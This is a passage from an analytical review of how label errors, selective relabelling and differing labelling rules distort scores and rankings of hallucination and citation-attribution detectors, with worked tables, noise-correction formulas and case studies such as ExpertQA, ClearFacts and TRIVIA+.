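Reviewers who checked only the claims where a model disagreed with the benchmark's label would get biased results, even if they made no mistakes themselves. Each verdict is either "supported" or "unsupported", so when the label and the model are both wrong, they agree, and the reviewers never see the claim.

| | Mistakes are independent | Half of the mistakes are shared |
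|---|---|---|
| Label and model both right | 810 | 850 |
| Only the label wrong | 90 | 50 |
| Only the model wrong | 90 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong labels found | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Model's accuracy on the original labels | 82% | 90% |
| Model's accuracy on the corrected labels | 91% | 95% |
| Model's true accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The corrections can only raise this model's score, because each one turns an apparent mistake into a correct answer. If the model's mistakes are independent of the labelers' mistakes, the corrected score is nearly right. If the model and the labelers share half of their mistakes, the reviewers find only half of the wrong labels, and the model seems to make half as many mistakes as it does. Shared mistakes are likely when a claim sounds true or the missing detail is easy to overlook.

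Medical statisticians call this procedure discrepant resolution, or discrepancy analysis. A laboratory compares a new test with an imperfect older one, then runs a third test only on the samples where the two differ. The systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* notes that experts typically advise against the practice because it gives biased estimates. The US Food and Drug Administration also warned about it in its 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, researchers evaluated a new test for respiratory infections and ran a third test on 86 conflicting results. The third test matched the new one in 55 cases, but the researchers reclassified none of them, because the third test was also fallible and they had used it only on disagreements.

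Checking only the labels that a model disagrees with can miss many errors. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard test for image classifiers, that people had since relabelled in full. By the new labels, 11.1% of the old ones were wrong. One older classifier disagreed with the old label on about a quarter of the photographs, and 28% of those had a wrong label. Checking only those photographs would therefore find about 63% of all wrong labels. It would miss the rest because the classifier had given the same wrong answer as the old label. The classifier had learned from ImageNet's own training labels, so a general language model may share fewer mistakes with a benchmark's labellers. Even full relabelling leaves some labels in dispute. A second team had relabelled the same photographs by accepting or rejecting classes that models proposed, and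 it found 15.7% of the old labels wrong. The two efforts agreed on whether the old label was right for 86% of the photographs.

The same bias complicates one of Seo and colleagues' main findings, that cleaning the labels changes which detectors look best. They compared nine detectors before and after cleaning:

| Detector | Macro-F1 before | Rank before | Macro-F1 on ClearFacts | Rank on ClearFacts |
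|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained to reason | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained to reason | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

Seo and colleagues conclude that faulty labels made the small MiniCheck look better than larger, more capable models. That may well be true, but four large language models chose which labels the reviewers would examine. If MiniCheck correctly disagreed with a wrong label that all four models accepted, the label stayed and MiniCheck's answer was counted as an error. The researchers reduced this bias by leaving the four models out of the ranking, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them and probably makes some of the same errors. The difference between fourth and fifth place is also too small to be meaningful.

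Every claim in GrayFacts is there because a strong model disagreed with its label, so similar models were bound to score badly against the original labels. o1 had a macro-F1 of 9.4, the small Llama 3.1 8B had 13.5 and MiniCheck had 30.9, although guessing would give about 50. Seo and colleagues suggest that the source datasets follow different conventions for ambiguous claims. Agreement between two models that took no part in the selection is better evidence of ambiguity than these scores. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with each other on 85.3% of ClearFacts but only 69.2% of GrayFacts.

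Nahum and colleagues' results have the same problem. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83% on the corrected labels, but it was one of the two models whose disagreements with the original labels determined which examples the reviewers saw. DeBERTa-v3, a small model fine-tuned on the original labels, fell from second place to eighth out of nine. Nahum and colleagues think it had learned the errors in its training data, which is plausible, but the way examples were selected for review would also have worked against it. They have a good argument that the review would have found fewer errors if the models had seen these benchmarks in training, because a model that had memorised the labels would repeat the wrong ones.

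Seo and colleagues answer the worry about missed errors by saying that preliminary experiments showed few faults among the claims they did not inspect, but they give no figures. A direct check would mix a random sample of agreements in with the disagreements, without telling the reviewers which are which, and use that sample to estimate how many errors remain. If the dataset is small enough, people can label all of it. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, did so for 900 answers to general questions. A second person independently labelled 300 of them, with a kappa of 0.81.

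ClearFacts may still contain faults that matter. *TriQua* (2026) reports an F1 of 87.6 on it for the newer model Qwen3.5, no better than the 88.7 that Seo and colleagues reported for o1 with worked examples in its prompt. The remaining errors could come from hard claims or from labels that the review failed to correct.

### Reviewers without the expertise

Nahum and colleagues call their two reviewers "experts" because both knew the task and its guidelines. That is probably the expertise that matters for judging a news summary or a sentence about Hillary Clinton. Atasoy and colleagues argue that hallucination is not tied to any one field. Their reviewers, an AI engineer and a research assistant, had no previous experience with hallucinations or with the subjects of the datasets.

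That argument is weaker for ExpertQA. A passage might report that a drug lowers blood pressure, while the claim is that the drug prevents strokes. A general reader might think this close enough, but a doctor would want evidence about strokes. If the original expert marked such a claim as unsupported, a language model and two AI researchers could easily agree to overturn a correct label. Some of the 21 "not attributable" labels that failed Seo and colleagues' review could be correct for this reason, though others are surely the original experts' mistakes.

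Using a stronger model as the reviewer does not solve this problem. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 medical exam questions, and all twelve missed the same 107. On 94 of those, at least eight models chose the same alternative to the official answer. Claude Opus 5.5 then judged the official answer to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107. Many of these verdicts may be right, since medical guidelines change. But Claude may have learned the same mistaken answers as the other twelve from similar texts, and only a doctor's independent judgement could show how often that happened.

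## Were the experts and the detectors judging the same thing?

An expert and a detector can disagree about a claim even if neither makes a mistake. The expert may have read a whole web page when the detector received only two sentences from it, or may have accepted a true detail that the detector was instructed to reject. Both happened in these benchmarks. These differences explain some of the low scores on ExpertQA but are probably not the main cause.

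### What the experts could see

Li and colleagues examined why GPT-3.5, prompted to reason step by step, disagreed with the labels in AttributionBench. They read the model's explanations for 321 errors, up to 50 from each of the seven datasets.

| What went wrong | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model overlooked or misread a detail | 66.0% | The source describes a party leader who fell out of favour. The model accepts the claim that he became a traitor. |
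| The text was too thin or ambiguous to settle the matter | 15.6% | The source says that "Pickler" won a televised dance contest. The claim names Kellie Pickler. |
| The label did not fit the text that the model received | 11.2% | The source says that by 2026 Ireland will have missed the finals for 24 years. The claim is that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. |
| Other causes, such as arithmetic or a misunderstanding of the task | 7.2% | |

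Most of the errors in the first row came from misreading or faulty inference. When GPT-3.5 wrongly accepted a claim, it had missed a detail of the claim 43% of the time and made a faulty inference 41% of the time. When it wrongly rejected one, it had usually misread the evidence or failed to make an inference that people make easily.

Li and colleagues add the second and third rows and attribute the total, 26.8%, to a difference in information. Annotators had often seen the whole web page, while the model got only an extract. Annotators also judged an answer's sentences in order, so they already knew what the earlier ones said. The researchers warn that the figure does not mean a quarter of the labels are wrong.

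The two published examples suggest that the 26.8% depends heavily on who sorts the errors, though two out of about 86 are too few to overturn it. In the first, the extract about Ireland does support the claim, apart from not naming the World Cup, because 24 years before 2026 is 2002. The label was right, and GPT-3.5 had misread the date as 1994. In the second, an annotator with the whole page would have known which Pickler had won, yet the label was "not attributable". A strict reading of the surname explains that label better than extra information does.

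In ExpertQA, experts were supposed to judge only the supplied passage. That rule should have prevented part of this problem, but it did not apply when the system gave only a link. Malaviya and colleagues cut Google results into passages of up to 1,000 tokens, about twice what the entailment model could take, so the model often saw only the two highest-scoring sentences, much less than the experts saw. A sentence that matters only in combination with another may score low by itself and be left out.

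Claims with several sources cause a similar difficulty. In one of Malaviya and colleagues' examples, Bing Chat lists radiological signs that a fetus has died. It cites one source for gas in the fetus or in certain blood vessels, and another for "Deuel's halo sign". The first source discusses gas in the fetus, and the second lists the halo sign. The expert considered the two sources together, as the instructions required, and marked the support "complete", but the entailment model rejected the claim.

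Neither source supports the whole sentence, so a detector that checks each source separately and requires one of them to support everything must reject it. Tang and colleagues avoided this problem in LLM-AggreFact by joining the sources into one text. A strict judge might still object that the published extracts do not mention the blood vessels, although the first extract is abridged and the full passage may mention them. Malaviya and colleagues found that claims with several sources were especially common in answers from Bing Chat and the systems that searched before answering.

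Dead links create a different problem, because the label "not applicable" doesn't indicate whether the missing page supported the claim. Tang and colleagues left such claims out. Li and colleagues counted full support as "attributable" and converted "all other labels" to "not attributable". If they applied that rule literally, claims with dead links or no evidence at all ended up in the unsupported class, which might help explain why AttributionBench has so many more unsupported claims from ExpertQA than LLM-AggreFact does. Rejecting a claim because the evidence text is empty does not show that a detector can read evidence.

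### Sentences that make no sense alone

Experts read each sentence as part of an answer to their own question. Detectors usually receive the sentence alone, and it may begin with "it" or "this". For example, Seo and colleagues found the statement "This is not considered overpopulation," but a reader can't tell what "this" refers to without the previous sentence.

Seo and colleagues tried to remove such statements before they reviewed any labels. They gave Llama 3.1 405B each statement without its document and asked whether the statement was verifiable, ambiguous or unverifiable. They kept only the verifiable ones, which removed about 42% of the items, including statements that depended on an unstated date or expressed an opinion. A second filter removed another 3% that copied the document almost word for word.

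Seo and colleagues also ran the first filter on 100 random statements from each dataset. The table compares some of these results with the best detector scores that Bergeron and colleagues found on the unfiltered datasets.

| Dataset | Statements that passed the filter, out of 100 | Best detector score |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal | 94 | 90.0 |
| WiCE | 74 | 83.0 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 62 | 79.4 |
| ClaimVerify | 41 | 75.9 |
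| ExpertQA | 37 | 60.9 |
| LFQA | 32 | 87.0 |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | 29 | 84.6 |
| RAGTruth | 15 | 86.1 |

Detectors do well on LFQA and RAGTruth, where even fewer statements passed than in ExpertQA, which suggests that unclear statements are not the main reason for ExpertQA's low scores. Detectors may do well on those two datasets because the document often supplies what the sentence leaves out. In a summary of a council meeting, "the motion" is presumably the one in the transcript. In ExpertQA, "this treatment" may refer to something in the previous sentence of the answer, while the cited page discusses several treatments. A missing referent could therefore lower detectors' scores more in ExpertQA, but GPT-4 barely improved in Tang and colleagues' rewriting experiment, which suggests that the effect is small.

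The pass rates also make the problem look worse than it is. Seo and colleagues designed the filter to keep only clearly verifiable statements, accepting that it would discard some good ones. They say the rates do not show what share of each dataset is verifiable.

Filtering seems to have raised scores a little before anyone corrected the labels. On the eleven LLM-AggreFact datasets, GPT-4o averaged 75.9 in Bergeron and colleagues' comparison and scored 76.8 on Seo and colleagues' filtered sample. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck scored 77.4 and 81.6, respectively. The two teams used different samples and measures, so these differences are rough.

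The filter makes the labels easier to interpret, but it also changes the test. The AIS definition depends on what a hearer would understand *in context*, and real answers contain many pronouns. Someone who runs a detector on a chatbot's answers can't discard two-fifths of the sentences. Giving both the labeller and the detector the preceding sentences would keep the test closer to ordinary use.

### What the experts knew

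Even when an expert and a detector judge the same text, the expert may know something that the detector doesn't use. One claim in ExpertQA is that you can raise the pH of acidic water by adding a base such as baking soda or calcium carbonate. The cited page, which is about swimming pools, says that pool keepers add acids or alkalis to change the pH, and it lists baking soda and sodium carbonate as substances that raise it. The published extract does not mention calcium carbonate.

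The expert marked the support "complete", presumably by reasoning as follows:

1. The page says that alkalis raise the pH.
2. Calcium carbonate is an alkali.
3. Calcium carbonate therefore raises the pH.

The second step comes from the expert's knowledge of chemistry. The entailment model did not supply that step and rejected the claim. Malaviya and colleagues describe this as a typical difference between the model and the experts. The model accepts a claim only if every part of it is in the evidence, while people fill gaps without noticing.

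ExpertQA's instructions allowed experts to assume "certain common sense facts" that the evidence left out. The hundreds of experts came from 32 fields and probably applied this rule differently, since a fact that is common sense to a chemist may be new to an architect. Chemists may also disagree about the missing fact, because calcium carbonate is a base that barely dissolves in neutral water, and many chemists reserve the word "alkali" for bases that dissolve.

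### Where partly supported claims go

A stricter expert would have marked the swimming-pool claim "partial", because the page covers baking soda but not calcium carbonate. AttributionBench and LLM-AggreFact both merge "partial" with the unsupported labels, so this one omission would have changed the label from "supported" to "unsupported".

A detector's score can change a great deal depending on whether partly supported claims count as supported or unsupported. In the earlier example of 100 claims, the 20 unsupported ones might include 12 with partial support and 8 with none.

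| Expert's label | Claims | Detector passes | Detector flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete support | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Partial support | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| No support | 8 | 1 | 7 |

If "partial" counts as unsupported, the detector catches 10 of 20 unsupported claims and has a balanced accuracy of 0.70. If "partial" counts as supported, it passes 81 of 92 supported claims and catches 7 of 8 unsupported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.88. Neither the detector's verdicts nor the expert's judgements change between the two calculations.

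Counting "partial" as unsupported follows the AIS definition and suits a reader who wants to rely on every word. But the benchmark then separates fully supported claims from claims with one detail missing, which is the hardest distinction for both people and detectors. Two experts who disagree about a single phrase give the claim opposite labels. Li and colleagues found that two-thirds of the errors involved fine detail, as one would expect from such a task.

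A different grouping would suit someone who mainly wants to catch citations unrelated to the claim. Hwang and colleagues' benchmark uses both groupings, since its citation precision accepts partial support and its citation recall does not. Splitting sentences into atomic claims would also help, because the claims about baking soda and calcium carbonate would each get their own label.

### Two rules for one label

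So far, the expert and the detector were at least meant to apply the same rule. Valjakka and colleagues studied benchmarks in which the two may use different rules to label an answer "hallucinated". In these benchmarks, a language model answers a question, and an automatic method labels the answer by comparing it with a short reference answer. These labels are then the standard for testing detectors.

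Let *a* be the answer, *R* the reference and *c* any claim in the answer. The strict rule is:

hallucinated(*a*, *R*) = 1 if, for some *c* in *a*, *R* does not entail *c*; otherwise 0

The factual rule is:

hallucinated(*a*, *R*) = 1 if, for some *c* in *a*, *R* contradicts *c*, or *c* is specific, checkable and false; otherwise 0

Under the strict rule, one claim that the reference doesn't cover is enough to condemn the answer. The factual rule requires a contradiction or a false detail. The two rules differ when a correct answer adds something true. Suppose the question is which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne":

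| Answer | Strict rule | Factual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | Not hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria | Hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
| Melbourne, the capital of Queensland | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| Sydney | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |

The second answer is a shortened version of a real one from the study, and the others are variations on it.

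Under the factual rule, any answer that contradicts the reference counts as hallucinated, even if the answer is true. If the reference gave the height of Mont Blanc as 4,087 metres, for example, an answer with the correct height would count as hallucinated. Vague answers and refusals pass, however unhelpful they are, as long as they contain no specific falsehood.

### What happens when only the rule changes

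Valjakka and colleagues asked three small language models 300 questions and labelled the 900 answers by the factual rule. Their two annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.808. The main annotator labelled 499 answers acceptable and 401 hallucinated.

Seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers. One prompt contained the strict rule and an instruction not to use outside knowledge. Another contained the factual rule and a note that information missing from the reference is not necessarily wrong. The kappas below are averages over the three models that wrote the answers, and the other columns are total errors across them.

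| Judge | Kappa, strict | Kappa, factual | Acceptable answers flagged, strict | Acceptable answers flagged, factual | Hallucinations missed, strict | Hallucinations missed, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 84 | 54 | 43 | 58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 381 | 76 | 4 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 | 0.72 | 255 | 58 | 15 | 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.65 | 172 | 65 | 50 | 90 |
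| Gemma-2-9B | 0.47 | 0.57 | 181 | 51 | 61 | 136 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.51 | 278 | 95 | 48 | 122 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.29 | 0.33 | 216 | 26 | 108 | 260 |

With the strict prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 76% of the answers that the annotator had accepted. With the factual prompt, it flagged only 15% of them. It also missed more hallucinations, but this increase was much smaller than the drop in false flags. The factual prompt can lead a weak judge to miss many hallucinations. Llama-3-8B missed 260 of the 401, perhaps because it did not know enough to recognise false details that the short reference did not cover.

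The factual prompt was also longer and gave the judge a series of questions to work through. To separate the rule from the format, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a long version of the strict prompt and a short version of the factual one, then ran all four with GPT-5-mini:

| | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Factual rule | 0.71 | 0.74 |

The choice of rule changed kappa by 0.30 or more, while the longer format raised it by only 0.03 under the factual rule and lowered it under the strict one.

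A further experiment tested whether true extra details caused the false alarms. The researchers took answers that both annotators had accepted and had GPT-5.6 Sol delete everything except the core answer. After people checked the deletions, 138 answers remained, and their average length fell from 48 words to 16. With the strict prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 52.9% of the originals but only 23.2% of the shortened versions. The extra material therefore caused more than half of these false alarms, but not all of them.

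The strict prompt was bound to do worse in this study, because the annotators had used the factual rule. The results show how much a judge's score can fall when a benchmark is meant to test one rule but its labels follow the other. They do not show that judges are better at applying one rule than the other, because Valjakka and colleagues did not collect labels under the strict rule.

The entailment model that Malaviya and colleagues had used on ExpertQA had the worst result. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it flagged 468 of the 499 acceptable answers. A two-word reference can hardly entail a full paragraph, so we can infer little from this result about how well the model reads a proper source. But benchmark builders who use such a model to label answers as true or false will mostly measure how closely each answer keeps to the reference.

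Stating a rule in the prompt does not ensure that a judge follows it. Given the same strict wording, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 acceptable answers and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 84. Claude may have treated true additions as harmless despite the instruction. That brought its judgments closer to the annotators' here, but it would be a fault in a test of strict support.

### Does a different rule explain the scores on ExpertQA?

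ExpertQA asked its experts to judge whether a claim was supported separately from whether it was true. On AttributionBench's version of ExpertQA, the entailment model was still stricter than the experts, and GPT-4 was more lenient. The entailment model rejected more than half of the claims that the experts considered supported. GPT-4, asked for a verdict without written reasoning, accepted 84% of those claims, but also about two-thirds of the ones that the experts had rejected.

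A better prompt fixed the strictness problem for GPT-5-mini in Valjakka and colleagues' study, but prompt changes brought only small overall gains when Li and colleagues tried them with GPT-3.5 on all seven datasets. One prompt asked the model to check every detail, and another also allowed reasonable inferences. The changes mostly exchanged wrong acceptances for wrong rejections, which suggests that strictness was not the whole problem.

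The fine-tuning results also make it unlikely that a consistent difference of rule is the main reason for the low scores. A model can learn an unusual rule from examples if the labellers apply it consistently, so if the experts had all allowed the same background knowledge, the models would have had a pattern to learn. Yet fine-tuning barely raised the best score on ExpertQA, while it helped a great deal on LFQA with half as many training claims. There would be no such pattern if each expert drew the line in a different place, or if the labels depended on parts of a page missing from the data. Inconsistent standards, missing information and plain mistakes are all still possible explanations, as is a lack of specialist knowledge in the models, which date from 2023 and early 2024.

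### Should an expert's background knowledge count?

Valjakka and colleagues accept that strict support is often the right target for summaries and for answers based on retrieved documents. Citations should let readers check a claim without trusting the writer. A pool owner who follows the link about pH will find nothing on calcium carbonate. The expert's label of "complete" shows that a chemist could accept the claim, but that is little help to a pool owner who doesn't know the chemistry.

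Lenient labels can also hide errors. Suppose the answer had named calcium chloride, which pool owners add to make water harder and which does not raise its pH. The page mentions neither compound, so a reader without chemistry has the same evidence for the false claim as for the true one. A detector of support should flag both. If the labels count the true one as supported, a detector needs chemical knowledge to score well, and the test starts to measure factuality.

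But banning all background knowledge would make almost every claim unsupported, because no source states everything. A reader of the extract about Ireland has to subtract 24 from 2026, and a reader of the radiology page has to know what the terms mean. A workable compromise is to let experts use their knowledge to understand the source, but not to add facts that its intended readers would lack. Using knowledge this way can also make an expert stricter than a layperson, as in the earlier example of blood pressure and strokes.

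What should count as common sense still depends on the readers. ExpertQA's questions came from specialists, so a chemist's common sense could be the proper standard for a chemist's question. That would be reasonable for a tool that only chemists use, but it is less suitable for a benchmark that pools 32 fields and gives the detector no information about who is asking.

### Judging citations in fuller context

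*CiteEval* (2025), a framework for evaluating citations, argues that the usual test, whether the cited source entails the claim, is a poor substitute for citation quality. It says a judge should also consider the user's question, the rest of the answer and all the passages the system retrieved, including those it did not cite.

There is a good case for this, because the rest of the answer would show what the word "this" refers to in the sentence about overpopulation. The other passages would show whether the system had a better source and failed to cite it. In the swimming-pool answer, if one of them listed calcium carbonate among the substances that raise pH, the fault would be a poorly chosen citation, but if none did, the system had added the detail without any source. The usual test doesn't distinguish these two faults, although they need different fixes.

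More context can also mislead a judge. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the user's question, it sometimes rejected a claim that the source supported, on the grounds that the source did not answer the question. The prompt had told it to ignore the question when reaching its verdict. Newer models may well handle this better. A judge who sees the whole answer could also treat one unsupported sentence as evidence for the next. The instructions would have to make clear that the answer is there to explain the claim, and that only the sources can support it.

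## What do faulty labels do to a detector's score?

Wrong labels usually make a good detector look worse than it is and shrink the differences between detectors. But if a detector makes the same mistakes as the labellers, wrong labels raise its score, and it can score higher than a perfect detector. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, tested a detector that was right about 74% of answers, but it scored 93% against labels from a similar language model.

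### When the mistakes are random

Suppose a share *e* of the labels is wrong, the labellers' mistakes are independent of the detector's, and the detector's true accuracy is *A*. The detector's verdict matches the label when both are right, which happens for a share *A*(1 − *e*) of claims, or when both are wrong, which happens for a share (1 − *A*)*e*.

observed accuracy = *A*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *A*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*A*

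| True accuracy | 5% of labels wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 0.85 | 0.815 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 (guessing) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With 10% of the labels wrong, a perfect detector scores 0.90. The gap between the detectors at 0.95 and 0.85 shrinks from ten points to eight, a factor of 1 − 2*e*, where *e* is the share of wrong labels. This kind of noise doesn't change the detectors' order, but if researchers tested each one on its own sample, they would need about two and a half times as many claims to be equally sure which was better.

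Anyone who knows *e* can reverse the calculation:

*A* = (observed accuracy − *e*) ÷ (1 − 2*e*)

If 10% of the labels are wrong, an observed score of 0.78 corresponds to a true score of (0.78 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 0.85. This calculation is a special case of a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the formula to LLM judges. If a judge marks a share *p* of answers as correct, and recognises a share *q*₁ of the correct answers and a share *q*₀ of the incorrect ones, the true share of correct answers is (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) ÷ (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1). Setting both *q*₀ and *q*₁ to 1 − *e*, where *e* is the share of wrong labels, gives the simpler version. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that the method fails when *q*₀ + *q*₁ = 1, because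 such a judge does no better than chance.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of *e*. For the same observed 0.78, an *e* of 0.05 gives a true accuracy of 0.81 and an *e* of 0.15 gives 0.90. Estimates of *e* from the relabelling studies differ by much more than these two values do. Dividing by 1 − 2*e* also magnifies sampling error, by a factor of 2.5 if 30% of the labels are wrong.

Comparing models is riskier still. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined the effect of measuring a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reusing them for another model. On biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1 for one judge was 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5. In that case, reusing one model's error rates for the other could rank the worse model higher with high confidence. In simulations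 where the error rates differed enough, correcting the comparison moved it further from the truth. Comparisons between detectors can go wrong in the same way if the labels favor one over another.

### When one kind of label is worse

Random label errors also do disproportionate harm when few claims are unsupported. Suppose 10 of 100 claims are unsupported and a tenth of the labels in each group are wrong. One unsupported claim is then labeled "supported" and nine supported claims are labeled "unsupported", so half of the 18 "unsupported" labels are wrong. Measured against these labels, a perfect detector has an accuracy of 0.90 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.74.

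A version of the formula covers this case. Let *u* be the share of "unsupported" labels that are wrong and *v* the share of "supported" labels that are wrong. If mistakes within each class are unrelated to the detector's, then

observed balanced accuracy = ½ + (1 − *u* − *v*) × (true balanced accuracy − ½)

Faulty labels shrink every detector's balanced accuracy towards one half by the same factor, so rankings by balanced accuracy stay the same even if the labellers were much too strict or too lenient. Rankings by plain accuracy may change, because labels that are too strict favour a strict detector.

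The earlier review of 100 ExpertQA claims gives a rough estimate of how much faulty labels matter. At least 21 of 50 "unsupported" labels did not hold up. If all 21 were wrong and every "supported" label was right, a perfect detector would score about 79%. A detector that scores 60% on the original labels, which is near the best result, would have a true balanced accuracy of about 67%, though the small sample alone makes anything from 64 to 73% plausible. Such faults therefore explain part of the low scores, but they would not lower a near-perfect detector's score to 60%. Some of the 21 labels were ambiguous rather than wrong, and the estimate fails if the labellers and detectors made the same mistakes.

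Automatic labels can be wrong for both hallucinated and acceptable answers. Valjakka and colleagues also labelled their 900 answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference, in the same order. This method labelled 195 of the 401 hallucinated answers as acceptable and 63 of the 499 acceptable answers as hallucinated. Scored against those labels, a perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of 73%.

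### When the detector shares the mistakes

Let *d* be the share of claims that the detector gets wrong, *e* the share with wrong labels, and *s* the share where both are wrong. The detector loses a point whenever exactly one of the two is wrong, so

observed accuracy = 1 − *d* − *e* + 2*s*

A perfect detector scores 1 − *e*. An imperfect one scores higher if 2*s* is greater than *d*, which means that more than half of its own mistakes are also in the labels. Here are three detectors on 100 claims with ten wrong labels:

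| Detector | Its mistakes | Mistakes also in the labels | True accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Shares most of the labellers' mistakes | 15 | 8 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Copies the labellers exactly | 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

If nothing is known about *s*, the true accuracy can be up to *e* above or below the observed accuracy. The gap between two detectors can therefore be off by up to 2*e*, so with 10% wrong labels, only a lead of more than 20 points would guarantee that one detector is more accurate. That is the worst case, but smaller reversals do occur. In the earlier study, cleaning the labels moved a small checker from second place to fifth. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found a similar reversal between two image classifiers and estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels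 were wrong across ten widely used test sets.

Shared mistakes are a particular danger when language models write the labels. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that LLM judges favour models similar to themselves, and that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more alike.

### The TRIVIA+ experiment

Chen and colleagues' TRIVIA+ benchmark shows how different kinds of label noise affect real detectors. Its 3,224 answers come from three language models, and each answer is based on a supplied text of up to 94,000 characters. The questions come from five existing datasets. To get more hallucinations, the researchers chose questions on which one model's answer shared few words with the reference answer.

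The paper describes its 18 labellers only as fluent in English. They marked each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary (for remarks that do not bear on the question). For about a third of the data, two people labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more people labelled it, and then another two if necessary. The researchers then removed the weakest labellers and collected three labels for each remaining sentence. The majority label stood, and one contradicted or unmentioned sentence made the whole answer "unfaithful". For example, an answer about the Battle of Gettysburg was unfaithful because it gave a casualty figure that was not in the text. Overall, 35% of answers were unfaithful.

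Chen and colleagues treat these labels as correct, but some are surely wrong. Individual labellers were right about 77% of the time after training, and agreement among three labellers had a kappa of only 0.46. If three such people voted independently on a two-way label, the majority would be right about 87% of the time. Removing the weakest labellers should have made the labels more accurate, but the "true" scores below still measure only agreement with the majority vote of careful labellers.

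The researchers then made four noisy versions of the labels:

- **LLM labels:** a language model judges every answer.
- **Dissenting worker:** one labeller's minority opinions replace the majority's, with more labellers added until enough labels have changed.
- **Dissenting label:** minority opinions from any labeller replace randomly chosen majority labels.
- **Random flips:** the label changes regardless of what anyone thought.

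The paper gives the noise level as 15% throughout, but the LLM labels matched the clean ones only 74.9% of the time, so about 25% of them were wrong.

Four of the five detectors use Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SelfCheckGPT generates three more answers and checks whether they are consistent with the original. The plain LLM judge is given only instructions, and the few-shot judge is also given three examples that it previously misjudged. The fourth detector is a version of the few-shot judge whose prompt was rewritten by an automatic tool. The fifth is a fine-tuned Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

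| Detector | Clean labels | LLM labels | Dissenting worker | Dissenting label | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 75.7 | 74.7 | 71.0 | 69.2 | 57.8 |
| LLM judge | 74.9 | – | 72.4 | 70.7 | 66.4 |
| Few-shot judge | 73.8 | 93.0 | 71.6 | 68.4 | 65.6 |
| Judge with rewritten prompt | 71.8 | 91.3 | 69.9 | 67.0 | 64.8 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 72.7 | 68.5 | 71.6 | 66.5 | 60.5 |

The LLM labels inflated the scores of the few-shot judge and the judge with the rewritten prompt, both variants of the plain judge, by more than 19 points each. The plain judge has no score against these labels, almost certainly because they were its own verdicts, since the prompt and the accuracy are the same. A perfect detector would have scored 74.9% on these labels, 18 points below the few-shot judge. By the formula for shared mistakes, about 22 of the few-shot judge's 26 mistakes per 100 answers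 were also in the labels. Correcting its score on the assumption that mistakes were random would give a true accuracy of 136%, which is impossible, so the assumption must be wrong.

Detector rankings and absolute scores are both unreliable when the labels are faulty. SelfCheckGPT had the highest accuracy on the clean labels but came far behind both judge variants on the LLM labels. F1 was also higher on the LLM labels for all four detectors with a score, and SelfCheckGPT's rose from 0.675 to 0.763. Part of this increase probably came from the LLM marking about 47% of answers as unfaithful, which makes a high F1 easier to reach.

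For the three judges, the simple formula predicts scores of 67.4, 66.7 and 65.3% after random flips, all within about a point of the measured scores. SelfCheckGPT fell ten points further than predicted, and the fine-tuned model fell five points further. These two detectors produce scores rather than verdicts, and Chen and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 on the test labels. The flipped labels probably changed those thresholds, which changed the detectors' verdicts. That would explain how SelfCheckGPT went from first place to last, even though random flips should preserve rankings.

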